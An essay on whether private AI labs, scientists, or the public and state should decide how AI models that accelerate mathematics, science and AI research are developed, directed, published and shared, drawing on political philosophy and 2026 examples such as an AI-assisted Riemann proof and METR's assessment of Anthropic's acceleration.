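# Who should decide how private labs use AI that accelerates science: authority, legitimacy and public input

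## The capabilities, the labs that hold them and the decisions at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now produce new results in mathematics, other sciences and AI development. A few private companies, usually called labs, build the most capable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each lab decides largely for itself how quickly to improve this research capability, what to use it on, what to publish and who else may use it. The debate over who should decide draws on political philosophy, the history of science policy and a series of disputes in 2026 between labs and the scientists whose fields they had entered.

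### What the models can do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and the communities that maintain Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No readable version came with it. Alpöge described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages and admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The result has no immediate practical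 use, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out, but many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis now hold unconditionally.

OpenAI had already been working at a larger scale. In August it published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. They came from an internal model, one that a lab uses itself but has not released. Willison (2026), a blogger on software, noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 a problem but did not say on how many other problems it had spent as much without success. OpenAI followed a September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with a mass release of manuscripts in October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems,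 and about half of the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared.

AI has fewer documented results outside mathematics, partly because no program can check a claim about a cell the way Lean checks a proof. Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, won a share of a Nobel prize in 2024 for the protein-folding model AlphaFold, and Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-out, has 17 candidate drug molecules in development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had found a system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. The system's function was still unknown in early October, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

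The labs also use their models for AI research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This figure deserves little weight because it came from informal polls, which METR itself regarded as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic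 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR's later study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

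### How far internal models run ahead

Much of this work came from models that nobody outside the lab could use. The best public evidence of how this affects scientists is a test from February 2026. Eleven mathematicians took ten lemmas (smaller results on the way to a larger theorem) from their own unpublished research, posted the questions, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try to prove them. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explained that the questions had to be ones a mathematician had encountered and solved in their own work, with no answer online for a model to find.

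The best public models proved two of the ten problems in the team's trials beforehand. During the week, amateurs and professionals solved one more by building "scaffolds", networks of models that check one another for mistakes. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems. Experts judged about five of its proofs correct. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved six, though one is disputed. Together the two companies solved perhaps eight problems and everyone else solved three, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

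The gap between eight and three shows how much more people inside the labs could get done that week than people outside, which is what matters to a working mathematician. It does not measure the difference between two models, because the team gave each public model a single attempt per question, while the companies had a week and their own computers. Better scaffolds or undisclosed human help could also explain part of the gap, though Google said that no human had intervened.

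The gap between the labs and the public may also close quickly. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report a second round, held in June, in which they ran every test themselves and admitted only systems built on public models. About 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave an answer that passed. The problems were new, so the scores are not exactly comparable with February's, but they suggest that the public lagged the labs by months rather than years. No internal model took part, so the round did not show how far the labs had advanced since February.

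METR's report supplies some of the missing evidence for one company. Anthropic had finished training three further models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when METR reported. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times for its acceleration. Infobae explained that METR's estimate was higher because it counted unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the width of the confidence interval. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor) that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. He added that the internal models rule that out. People outside the lab therefore lacked some of the evidence they needed to judge its speed, as well as access to the models.

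Most of that evidence is still not public. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

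### Five decisions

People who argue about whether labs have "too much control" often have different decisions in mind. A lab with a strong research capability has to make at least five, and they affect different people.

The decision about how fast to develop the capability affects nearly everyone. Faster progress brings both new treatments and new hazards sooner, and it leaves governments, employers and safety researchers less time to prepare. Few of the people who bear the risk have any dealings with the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. At the time, METR was still inside Anthropic measuring how much the company had sped up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported the two together.

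Labs also decide which problems their models work on. Mathematics attracts them partly because a computer can verify the answers, and labs train models by rewarding verified answers. The article in Hindustan Times reported speculation that OpenAI's mass release of proofs was a by-product of such training. If so, labs may choose problems for their usefulness to the lab rather than their importance to anyone else. The choice affects scientists in the chosen field at once, but the people who lose most may be patients with a disease that no lab took up, and they are unlikely to know it. This decision also affects the first, since a lab that uses its models for AI research speeds up its next model.

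A lab that has a result must decide when to release it, in what form, after how much checking and under whose name. These decisions affect the researchers who must verify the work, those who have spent years on the same problem, and students who will learn the subject from whatever explanation exists. Checking takes a lot of work. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models in the February test had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

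The decision about who may use the tool matters most to scientists in universities, smaller companies and countries without a lab of their own. They can't easily build a substitute, because only a few of the richest companies can afford the data and computing power needed to train a leading model. Alpöge's announcement did not specify which version of Claude had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so other number theorists could not tell from it whether they could buy the same help.

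The last decision is what to withhold as dangerous. It arises with dual-use findings, which can be used for both good and harm. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in a joint statement in December 2026 but kept their methods secret. Publishing such a finding exposes the people an attacker would target, while secrecy deprives others of the chance to build a defence or put the finding to good use. Neither group can object to a decision it hasn't heard of. Motives are also hard to separate here. McCandlish gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same redactions, and an outsider can't tell which would have been enough alone.

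A good argument for a lab's control over one of these decisions may not justify its control over another. Owning a model is a natural reason to let a lab choose its customers, but a much weaker reason to let it choose how much risk strangers should bear.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to settle a matter in fact, with or without a right to do so. Labs have power over all five decisions because they have the models, the computers and the staff. Authority is a recognised right to make a decision that others are expected to accept. When Alpöge messaged "Dario", apparently Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the proof, he treated the company as having authority over the announcement, as employees usually do. A number theorist in Paris has no contract with Anthropic and would need some other reason to accept its choice. A regulator may have authority without power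 if it has a legal right to inspect a lab but nobody on its staff who could make sense of the data.

Legitimacy has a normative and a descriptive sense. An authority is legitimate in the normative sense if it is rightful, which only argument can establish. It is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it as rightful, which a survey can measure. An authority can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. People may accept a lab's authority over the pace of research because they have never heard of internal models, and they may reject the outcome of a fair procedure because they dislike it.

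The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimate authority, most fully in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from participation, and a decision has it to the extent that it reflects the preferences of the people it binds. Output legitimacy comes from how good the results are for those people. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, whose voters had little direct control over its policies and whose defenders pointed to the results instead. Labs are in a similar position, but the public has even less control over their decisions. If a lab cured a major disease without consulting anybody, its claim to legitimacy would rest wholly on output.

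That claim is hard to support. In Scharpf's account, a lab's record of good choices is not enough; there must be institutions, such as elections or independent expert bodies, that give decision-makers reason to serve the public's interest and not just their own. People also disagree over what a good result is. Those who think mathematics aims at truth would count a proof that no human has read through as a success, while those who think it aims at understanding would call it unfinished. Finally, output legitimacy depends on comparing results with the alternative, but for the pace of development, where the stakes are highest, nobody can observe a world in which the labs went slower.

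### Levels of influence

Public input also comes in degrees. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on urban policy in the US government, complained in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that officials used the word "participation" for everything from propaganda to real control. Her ladder had eight rungs, and the bottom two, "manipulation" and "therapy", were ways of managing citizens while pretending to involve them. On the rung she called "placation", citizens advise and officials remain free to ignore them. Replacing that rung with a duty to give reasons, dropping the bottom two and merging the top two leaves five levels. A town that wants to close its high street to cars could use any of the five.

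| Level of influence | What participants can count on | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | They learn what the decision-maker plans | The council sends out a leaflet with the closing date |
| Consulted | They can give a view, which the decision-maker may ignore | Residents fill in a questionnaire |
| Owed a reasoned answer | The decision-maker must reply in public and give reasons | The council answers the main objections before it acts |
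| Sharing the decision | Nothing happens unless both sides agree | Councillors and a residents' committee must both approve the plan |
| Deciding | Their choice binds the decision-maker | A local vote settles it |

Arnstein thought citizens should generally be higher up. One can use the levels without agreeing, since a town might reasonably hold a vote on the street but only send a leaflet about repairing a burst pipe. METR's report brought the public only part of the way to the first level on the pace of Anthropic's research, because of what the company had removed.

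Either the public or experts can take part at any level. Public input means any organised way for people outside both the lab and the expert field to influence a decision. Expert input is influence by the scientists whose field the decision affects. They are not a representative sample of the public, because they have specialist knowledge and, unlike most people, careers at stake. If a lab let a panel of number theorists veto the release of a proof, that would be expert input at the fourth level, but not public input.

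## The arguments for leaving decisions to owners or to scientists

Owners and scientists could each claim authority over a lab's decisions without asking the public. Owners can argue that the model belongs to them, and scientists can argue that they know best how discovery works and which results matter. Both are claims to legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning a right to decide, so neither can be settled by pointing out that labs already have the power or that most people put up with it.

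### The owner's claim

Written out in steps, the owner's argument runs like this:

1. People who build something with their own money, from materials they came by fairly, may use it as they like unless they coerce or otherwise wrong somebody.
2. The lab built its model in that way.
3. Solving a theorem coerces nobody and wrongs nobody.
4. The search for truth deserves more protection than other uses of property, because nobody should need permission to investigate a question.
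5. The lab may therefore choose what its model investigates, and outsiders should not interfere without a very strong reason.

The argument for leaving decisions to owners is easier to defend because its conclusion is modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a duty to obey from a duty not to interfere. Foreign governments, for example, must not interfere with a legitimate state, but they need not obey its laws. Similarly, a lab that uses a model to work on a theorem asks only that others not interfere, and gives mathematicians no orders.

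The appeal to freedom of inquiry has substance. "We just genuinely care about this endeavour," OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says in the Hindustan Times article. Many of the company's researchers used to be scientists or mathematicians, and they did not give up their freedom of inquiry when they left a university. After OpenAI's October release, one group of mathematicians complained that the profession had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) invited readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught clerk from Madras who had sent him pages of new identities. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks outsiders need the profession's permission, although Ramanujan could not have worked through hundreds of a field's open problems at once.

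Freedom of inquiry also comes with duties. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2025), in *Against Campus 'Debate'*, points out that most doctrines of free speech protect lies in politics, while academic freedom is incompatible with deception. A lab that claims the protection scholars get must also accept their obligations. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts that it misleadingly called "reasoning traces". Keeping a prompt secret is not lying, but it is how a business behaves, and a lab that behaves like a business can expect only the weaker protection that businesses get.

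### Bystanders, borrowed knowledge and a scarce tool

The premise that proving a theorem wrongs nobody looks doubtful to people whose careers depend on unproved theorems. Digi24's *Ar putea fi „cel mai important moment din istoria matematicii”* reports Daniel Litt's fear that if people come to believe AI has "solved mathematics", funders will stop supporting mathematicians and talented students will choose other careers. Those students never agreed to the risk. The owner's best reply comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that anyone who wins a competitive examination or succeeds in a crowded profession gains at other people's expense, but that the losers have no right to protection unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. On this view, a professor whom OpenAI fairly beats to a proof has no right to protection.

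Mill's reply does not cover people who were never competing. These include patients whose hospital records are put at risk when a lab publishes a weakness in the encryption that guards them, and people who would bear the hazards of a faster pace. An owner might say that they have consented, by using AI products or by not objecting. Philosophers have debated the same argument about citizens and states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the difficulties. A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does and if objecting is easy and carries little penalty. David Hume compared the citizen who stays in his country to a man carried onto a ship by others, who does not accept the captain's authority merely by declining to jump into a stormy sea. People who have never heard of internal models have had no chance to object, and a customer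 who cancels a subscription still lives with whatever the lab does next. People affected in these ways may be owed only protection from harm, or they may be owed a say in the decision, as supporters of the all-affected principle believe.

Labs also probably did not build their models purely from their own resources. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited protein structures since 1971, many of them funded by government grants. Language models learned mathematics from mathematicians' papers. David Deming, the dean of Harvard College, says in an interview with Mounk that Claude has "basically downloaded all of human history" (*David Deming on the Future of Universities in the Age of AI*).

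If someone says the public already owns a share of the model, the owner can reply that using knowledge does not use it up. A mathematician who builds on Euler takes nothing from Euler's heirs, and a drug company does not become public property by hiring chemists from state universities. Scientists publish so that others will use their work. This seems a fairly good answer, though it works less well for books and articles whose authors wanted payment. But it relies on a custom of building freely on one another's results, and a lab that has gained so much from that custom ought to keep it up. This gives the lab a reason to publish its methods, but does not give outsiders a right to choose which problems it works on.

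The scarcity of the tool raises an old worry about property. John Locke thought people could acquire unowned land by working it only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick kept a weaker version of this condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under his version, nobody may take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes for the water. But a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because other people can still get the ingredients and are no worse off than if he had never invented it. The lab's best reply is that its model is like the drug, since withholding it leaves others no worse off than if the lab had never built it.

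The strength of this reply depends on whether other people can get the ingredients. The second First Proof test supports the lab, because public models did well only months after the labs' internal ones. The cost of training a leading model counts against the lab. Hindustan Times also reports a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI systems will be fully capable of developing better AI systems by 2028. This counts against the lab too, because the first lab to have such a system might become impossible to catch.

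Good open problems are also more like waterholes than like drugs, because labs did not invent them and a proof can use one up. A field may take decades to find the ones worth working on. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, and the company reported full or partial solutions to 372 problems. Solved problems suggest new ones, but at that price a lab can use up a field's best questions faster than the field can replace them. Other people are then worse off than if the model had never existed.

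### The scientist's claim

The classic case for leaving science to scientists is by the Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*. It explains why scientists should be free of direction. To explain why anyone else should accept their decisions, one can add a test of authority from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The combined argument, which neither of them made, has six steps:

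1. Science advances fastest when the person most competent to take each step takes it.
2. No central authority can know who that is, because each step depends on results that nobody can predict.
3. Scientists can work it out among themselves by following one another's published results and judging one another's work.
4. An authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment.
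5. Everyone has reason to want science to advance.
6. Scientists should therefore decide what science investigates, and everyone else should accept their decisions.

Polanyi compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away, few will fit together. If one person directs the others, the group does no better than that person would alone. The group does best when everyone works in sight of everyone else and looks for the next gap each time a piece goes in. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlaps form chains of criticism that reach from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi therefore saw authority in science as mutual, held "between scientists, not above them".

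Polanyi's evidence came largely from his own experience. In 1945 a British funding body asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial, and the scheme petered out within a year. He also recalled a BBC programme in January 1945 on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story is good evidence that nobody can foresee what basic research will lead to, but it weakens the idea that central direction ruins science, because the US government directed the bomb project from the start. Polanyi could answer that the project was applied science. As Márta Fehér explains, he sharply distinguished pure science, which aims only at truth, from applied science, which serves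 practical ends. He openly left industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. Even so, one failed committee, described by Polanyi, who had opposed it, is weak evidence for his claim that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

It is unclear whose side he would take in a quarrel between a lab and a mathematics department. A lab might be another helper with the puzzle, but a lab with an internal model is more like a helper who takes away a pile of pieces and returns with a finished corner, without showing anyone how it was put together. Labs also escape some of the mutual criticism. The biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026), in *The Weimar of knowledge*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer publish in journals because their reputation gets their papers read anyway, although DeepMind still does.

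Labs have expertise. Some mathematicians have left universities for OpenAI, Google and various start-ups, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But those mathematicians may have lost their independence. In Polanyi's republic a mature scientist has no superior, whereas an employee has a boss who answers to investors. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, finds Polanyi's conclusions too strong but thinks his warnings about economic influence on science still deserve attention.

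Even if Polanyi was right about how science works, knowing best is not the same as having the right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a doctor who makes a diagnosis a theoretical authority, because the diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority gives people reasons to act. A number theorist who declares a proof correct has only theoretical authority.

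Raz's test, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), offers one way to argue from expertise to authority. If a charity's trustees want to reduce deaths from malaria, and a panel of specialists picks better projects than they do, the trustees will serve their own aim better by following the panel. They should also let its choice replace their own hunches, not just weigh it alongside them. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, defended a revised version in which the test applies only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself, which would rule out a panel that chose people's spouses.

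Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A neighbour who understands pensions may give advice that it would be foolish to ignore, but the neighbour has no right to insist that anyone follow it. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that good outcomes cannot fully explain the authority of a democratic vote. Darwall's objection seems right about scientists. Their knowledge is an excellent reason to listen to them, but they need something more, such as a law or an agreement, to have a right to decide.

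### Who sets the aims

The charity's trustees already knew that they cared about malaria. A panel of malaria specialists could not have told them whether to care about malaria or deafness. Likewise, even if everyone wants science to advance, it doesn't follow that scientists should decide, because people want different things from science and scientists have no special knowledge of which should come first.

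In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed an ideal he called "well-ordered science". He imagined a group of people who represent the range of outlooks in a society. Each member starts with their own wishes for research. Experts explain what each field has found and might find next, and the members learn about one another's needs and revise their wishes. Once the group has a list of aims, experts estimate how likely different projects are to achieve them. The group then settles the budget and excludes methods it considers immoral. Science is well ordered if its real agenda matches the one this discussion would have produced. Kitcher rejected a popular vote on research, which he thought would be a tyranny of the ignorant, and he did not require anyone to hold the discussion.

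Kitcher's ideal gives grounds for criticising how research money is spent. Diseases of poor countries have long received little of it relative to the number of people they kill, and it is hard to believe that informed people who took one another's needs seriously would have chosen that. Polanyi would have objected that nobody can order discoveries in advance, and he was content that his republic "offers no part to the popular will". His objection is strong against a plan for number theory but weaker when someone has to divide a budget between number theory and malaria, because his own rule, to put money where scientific merit is highest, would favour whichever subject was more scientifically interesting. The bigger problem with Kitcher's ideal is that the discussion is imaginary, so anyone with a favourite project can claim that the citizens would have picked it.

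American politicians fought over a practical version of the question in the 1940s. Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, wanted a federal science agency whose head answered to the president and took advice from scientists and from groups such as labour and consumers. He also wanted the public to own the patents on inventions it had paid for. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run wartime research, set out a rival plan in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He also wanted public funding, but under a part-time board from outside government that would choose its own director. Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it for showing "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". Under the law that created the National Science Foundation in 1950, the president appoints both the director and the board. Scientists still had most of the say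 over individual grants because the foundation relied on them to review proposals.

That was a sensible division of labour, with politicians answering for the money and scientists judging the projects. A lab can fairly object that Kilgore's case began with taxpayers' money, while the lab spends its investors' money. But a company can't use Bush's argument for scientific self-rule either, because he was asking the public to trust a board that represented no special interest.

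### Is it special pleading?

An Economist editorial on OpenAI's October release, published in Greek by cna.gr, rejected the scientists' claim, arguing that academics have no more right than any other profession to dictate how knowledge is produced. It argued that no single profession should control the search for truth because everyone benefits from it, and that if AI now produces the proofs, universities may have to stop building careers on proving things. It added that people can use a result without understanding it, as they do when they take paracetamol for headaches although nobody fully knows how it works.

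Some academics criticize their own profession just as harshly. Ian Richardson's *In the AI era, the human struggle can no longer be the point of research* (2026) calls the rush to regulate AI in scholarship "institutional self-preservation". In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, published in Asterisk, a social scientist worries that professors could become "a sort of dockworkers union of knowledge".

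Scholars' self-interest is a good reason to deny them a veto, but it does not show that they are wrong about what a result is for. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Benjamin Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and proofs as its residue. The Economist's reporting was more sympathetic than its editorial. One article, which also appeared in Mint as *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, called the mathematicians' case "not entirely special pleading", because people who attack hard problems invent tools that prove useful elsewhere. For example, sixteenth-century mathematicians thought imaginary numbers were useless, but electrical engineers now depend on them.

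The comparison with paracetamol is therefore weakest for pure mathematics. Paracetamol relieves a headache whether or not the patient understands it, but most of the value of a proof about prime numbers lies in what people learn from it and do next. Polanyi wrote that scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, accuracy, importance to the rest of the field, intrinsic interest and originality. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether it matters. OpenAI seems to agree. In a passage quoted in Reece's *AI-assisted science* (2026), the company called its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

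It is uncertain how long scholars will keep this advantage. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new proofs could do many new things with them, but he allows that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. If that worked, the scholars' claim would weaken. For now, their position is closer to that of The Economist's leader than it sounds. The leader also called for labs to submit their work to peer review and publish their methods and code, so the main disagreement is over who picks the problems.

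### Running an internal model on a famous problem

The owner's claim to decide is strongest when a lab wants to run an internal model on a famous open problem. OpenAI did this with the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and the model took 88 hours, according to Mint. The lab uses its own machines, and nobody owns the problem. Specialists who had hoped to solve it have lost to a competitor, but that gives them no right to stop the run.

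Under Raz's test, specialists' authority over the lab depends on what the lab is trying to do. If it wants to advance mathematics, as Chen says OpenAI does, it would probably do better to let specialists tell it which problems are worth solving outright and which are worth more as training for people. If it wants publicity, or practice for its models, specialists cannot help it and so have no authority under the test. A lab could then escape their authority by having worse motives, a strange result that is another reason to doubt that the test is enough to settle who has authority. Kitcher's citizens might wonder why the lab had not spent the 88 hours on a disease, which would give the lab a reason to reconsider but would hardly give the citizens a right to redirect its computers.

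The case changes if the lab also trains its models on their own findings. In Hindustan Times, Pushmeet Kohli, who heads Google DeepMind's science team, describes science and mathematics as "the playground" for AI, a source of challenges that drive innovation. Choosing a run that makes the next model stronger is partly a decision about how fast AI develops. Faster development puts people at risk rather than just disappointing competitors, and an expert on fluid equations knows no better than anyone else how much of that risk those people should bear.

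## The arguments for giving the public or the state authority

If neither owners nor scientists have a right to settle how much risk other people should bear, an obvious alternative is to let the people who bear it decide. This follows from what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. It illustrates the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas builds an enormous gun and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Texas doesn't object because its politics are libertarian, the US government is too dysfunctional to notice, and people in the countries with worse storms can't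 vote in either place.

A lab that speeds up AI development is in a position similar to the billionaire's. Under the all-affected principle, the rest of the world should have a say, but working out who counts as affected is surprisingly hard.

### Whom a decision affects

Fung and Gray recount that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. He also pointed out its absurdities. Residents of one city might belong to different electorates for schools and for zoning, and people who pay more tax could demand more influence. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

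Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), found a deeper problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, and that depends on who votes, so nobody can use the principle to draw up the list of voters beforehand.

A lab that wants the people affected by a decision to make it would have to know the outcome first, because the outcome determines who is affected. Suppose the lab finds a method that could break a widely used form of encryption. If it publishes the method, everyone whose bank or hospital relies on that encryption has something to lose. If it gives the method only to its own government, the people who most need a say are those whose messages that government would like to read. If it deletes the method, hardly anyone is worse off except the researchers.

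Goodin's solution is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepted that this leads to a single worldwide democracy in which everyone may vote on everything. He conceded that it may be politically impossible, but thought that including too many people would do no harm because, if people vote purely on their interests, those with no stake will vote at random and make no difference to the result. That seems doubtful for AI. Most people have no stake in a theorem about prime numbers, but many have opinions about AI companies and would vote accordingly.

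*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading, which includes everybody, is the only coherent one, but objects that such a principle cannot mark where one electorate ends and another begins. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues instead that appeals to the principle do not properly explain what is wrong with being affected. Robert Nozick had made a similar point with a story about four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice may change all their lives, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Similarly, a mathematician who loses a race to a lab may be affected by the lab's decisions without having a right to vote on them.

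*Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do instead of widening its membership. A group could be free to run its own affairs, as individuals are, as long as it does not injure others. A lab could choose which theorems to work on but could not publish a working attack on hospital records. The proposal works well where everyone agrees on what counts as an injury. It helps much less with the pace of AI development, because somebody would still have to decide how large a risk counts as an injury.

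### Whom a decision binds

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives people a vote only on decisions that bind them. It comes from the traditional justification of democracy, that citizens should control a government because it can force them to obey. The two principles lead to very different conclusions about the encryption method and about a proof in pure mathematics.

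| Lab's result | People it affects directly | People it might affect, on Goodin's reading | People the lab's decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in pure mathematics | Specialists, their students and the journals that check it | Nearly everyone, because the result may have uses that nobody foresees | The lab's staff |
| A method that could break encryption | Anyone whose bank, hospital or phone relies on the encryption | Everyone | The lab's staff |

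A lab can't always tell in advance how many people will have a claim to a say in its work. G. H. Hardy was proud that number theory had no practical use, but since the 1970s much of the world's encryption has depended on how hard it is to factor large numbers. A lab using a model to prove something about primes might find a faster way to factor them. The number of people with a claim would then rise from a few thousand to a few billion, after the lab had already chosen the problem.

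Under the all-subjected principle, outsiders get no vote in either case. This seems right for the proof but odd for the encryption method, which could expose a stranger's medical records even though nobody has ordered the stranger to do anything. The public gains a right to vote only when a state steps in. If a legislature forbids the lab to publish, or orders hospitals to change their software, the people under that law have a right to vote for the legislators. They therefore have influence through the legislature rather than the lab's board, and people in other countries have none.

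The principle, read strictly, also supports giving the lab's own staff a vote, because their employer can tell them what to work on. This workplace democracy might protect employees who object to a project on safety grounds and fear for their jobs. But it would not help outsiders much if the staff favored speed as much as the board did.

A more modest use of the all-affected principle avoids some of these difficulties. Fung and Gray describe it as a tripwire that should prompt an investigation when a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. They also note that influence can take forms other than a vote, such as a right to speak or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects. Specialists might then be owed a reasoned answer about a proof, while people who rely on encryption could claim more. But the lab can't consult those people about the method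 without warning potential attackers that it exists, so somebody would have to act on their behalf.

### Power without commands

The philosopher Seth Lazar's work helps to explain why the encryption method needs public justification even though it binds nobody. In *Power and AI* (2022), he treats power over people as the ability to change their prospects, their options or what they believe and want, which is broader than the power to settle a decision. When AI creates or strengthens such power, Lazar thinks the power must have a good purpose, fair procedures for its use and the right holder. A lab that means well has met only the first requirement. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the power is legitimate in the normative sense.

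By this definition, a lab gains power over everyone who relies on the encryption as soon as its model finds the method, even if the lab never uses it. A proof about primes gives the lab very little power over anyone. Lazar was mainly concerned with AI systems that rank, filter and make decisions about people, such as those that choose what social media users see. Extending his argument to research seems fair, because his definition depends on what the holder of power can do to people.

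The examples of drug companies and central banks, which also change the prospects of millions, support Lazar's argument rather than undermine it. Drug companies have to show their trial data to regulators, and central banks explain their decisions to legislatures.

### A test for institutions without an electorate

Bodies like the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also affect people in nearly every country without answering to a worldwide electorate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) proposed a standard of normative legitimacy that such bodies could realistically meet. They argued that the consent of states was not enough, because many states are tyrannies and cannot confer legitimacy they lack. They also considered worldwide democracy unachievable because there is no worldwide political community to run it.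 Their standard combines the continuing consent of democratic states, three qualities in the institution itself, and enough openness for outsiders to check on the institution and challenge its aims.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard of legitimacy for institutions that issue rules and claim a right to do so. It can also be applied to a lab that makes all its decisions alone. Even if the lab gives outsiders no orders, it wants them not to interfere, and on their account legitimacy gives people a reason not to interfere.

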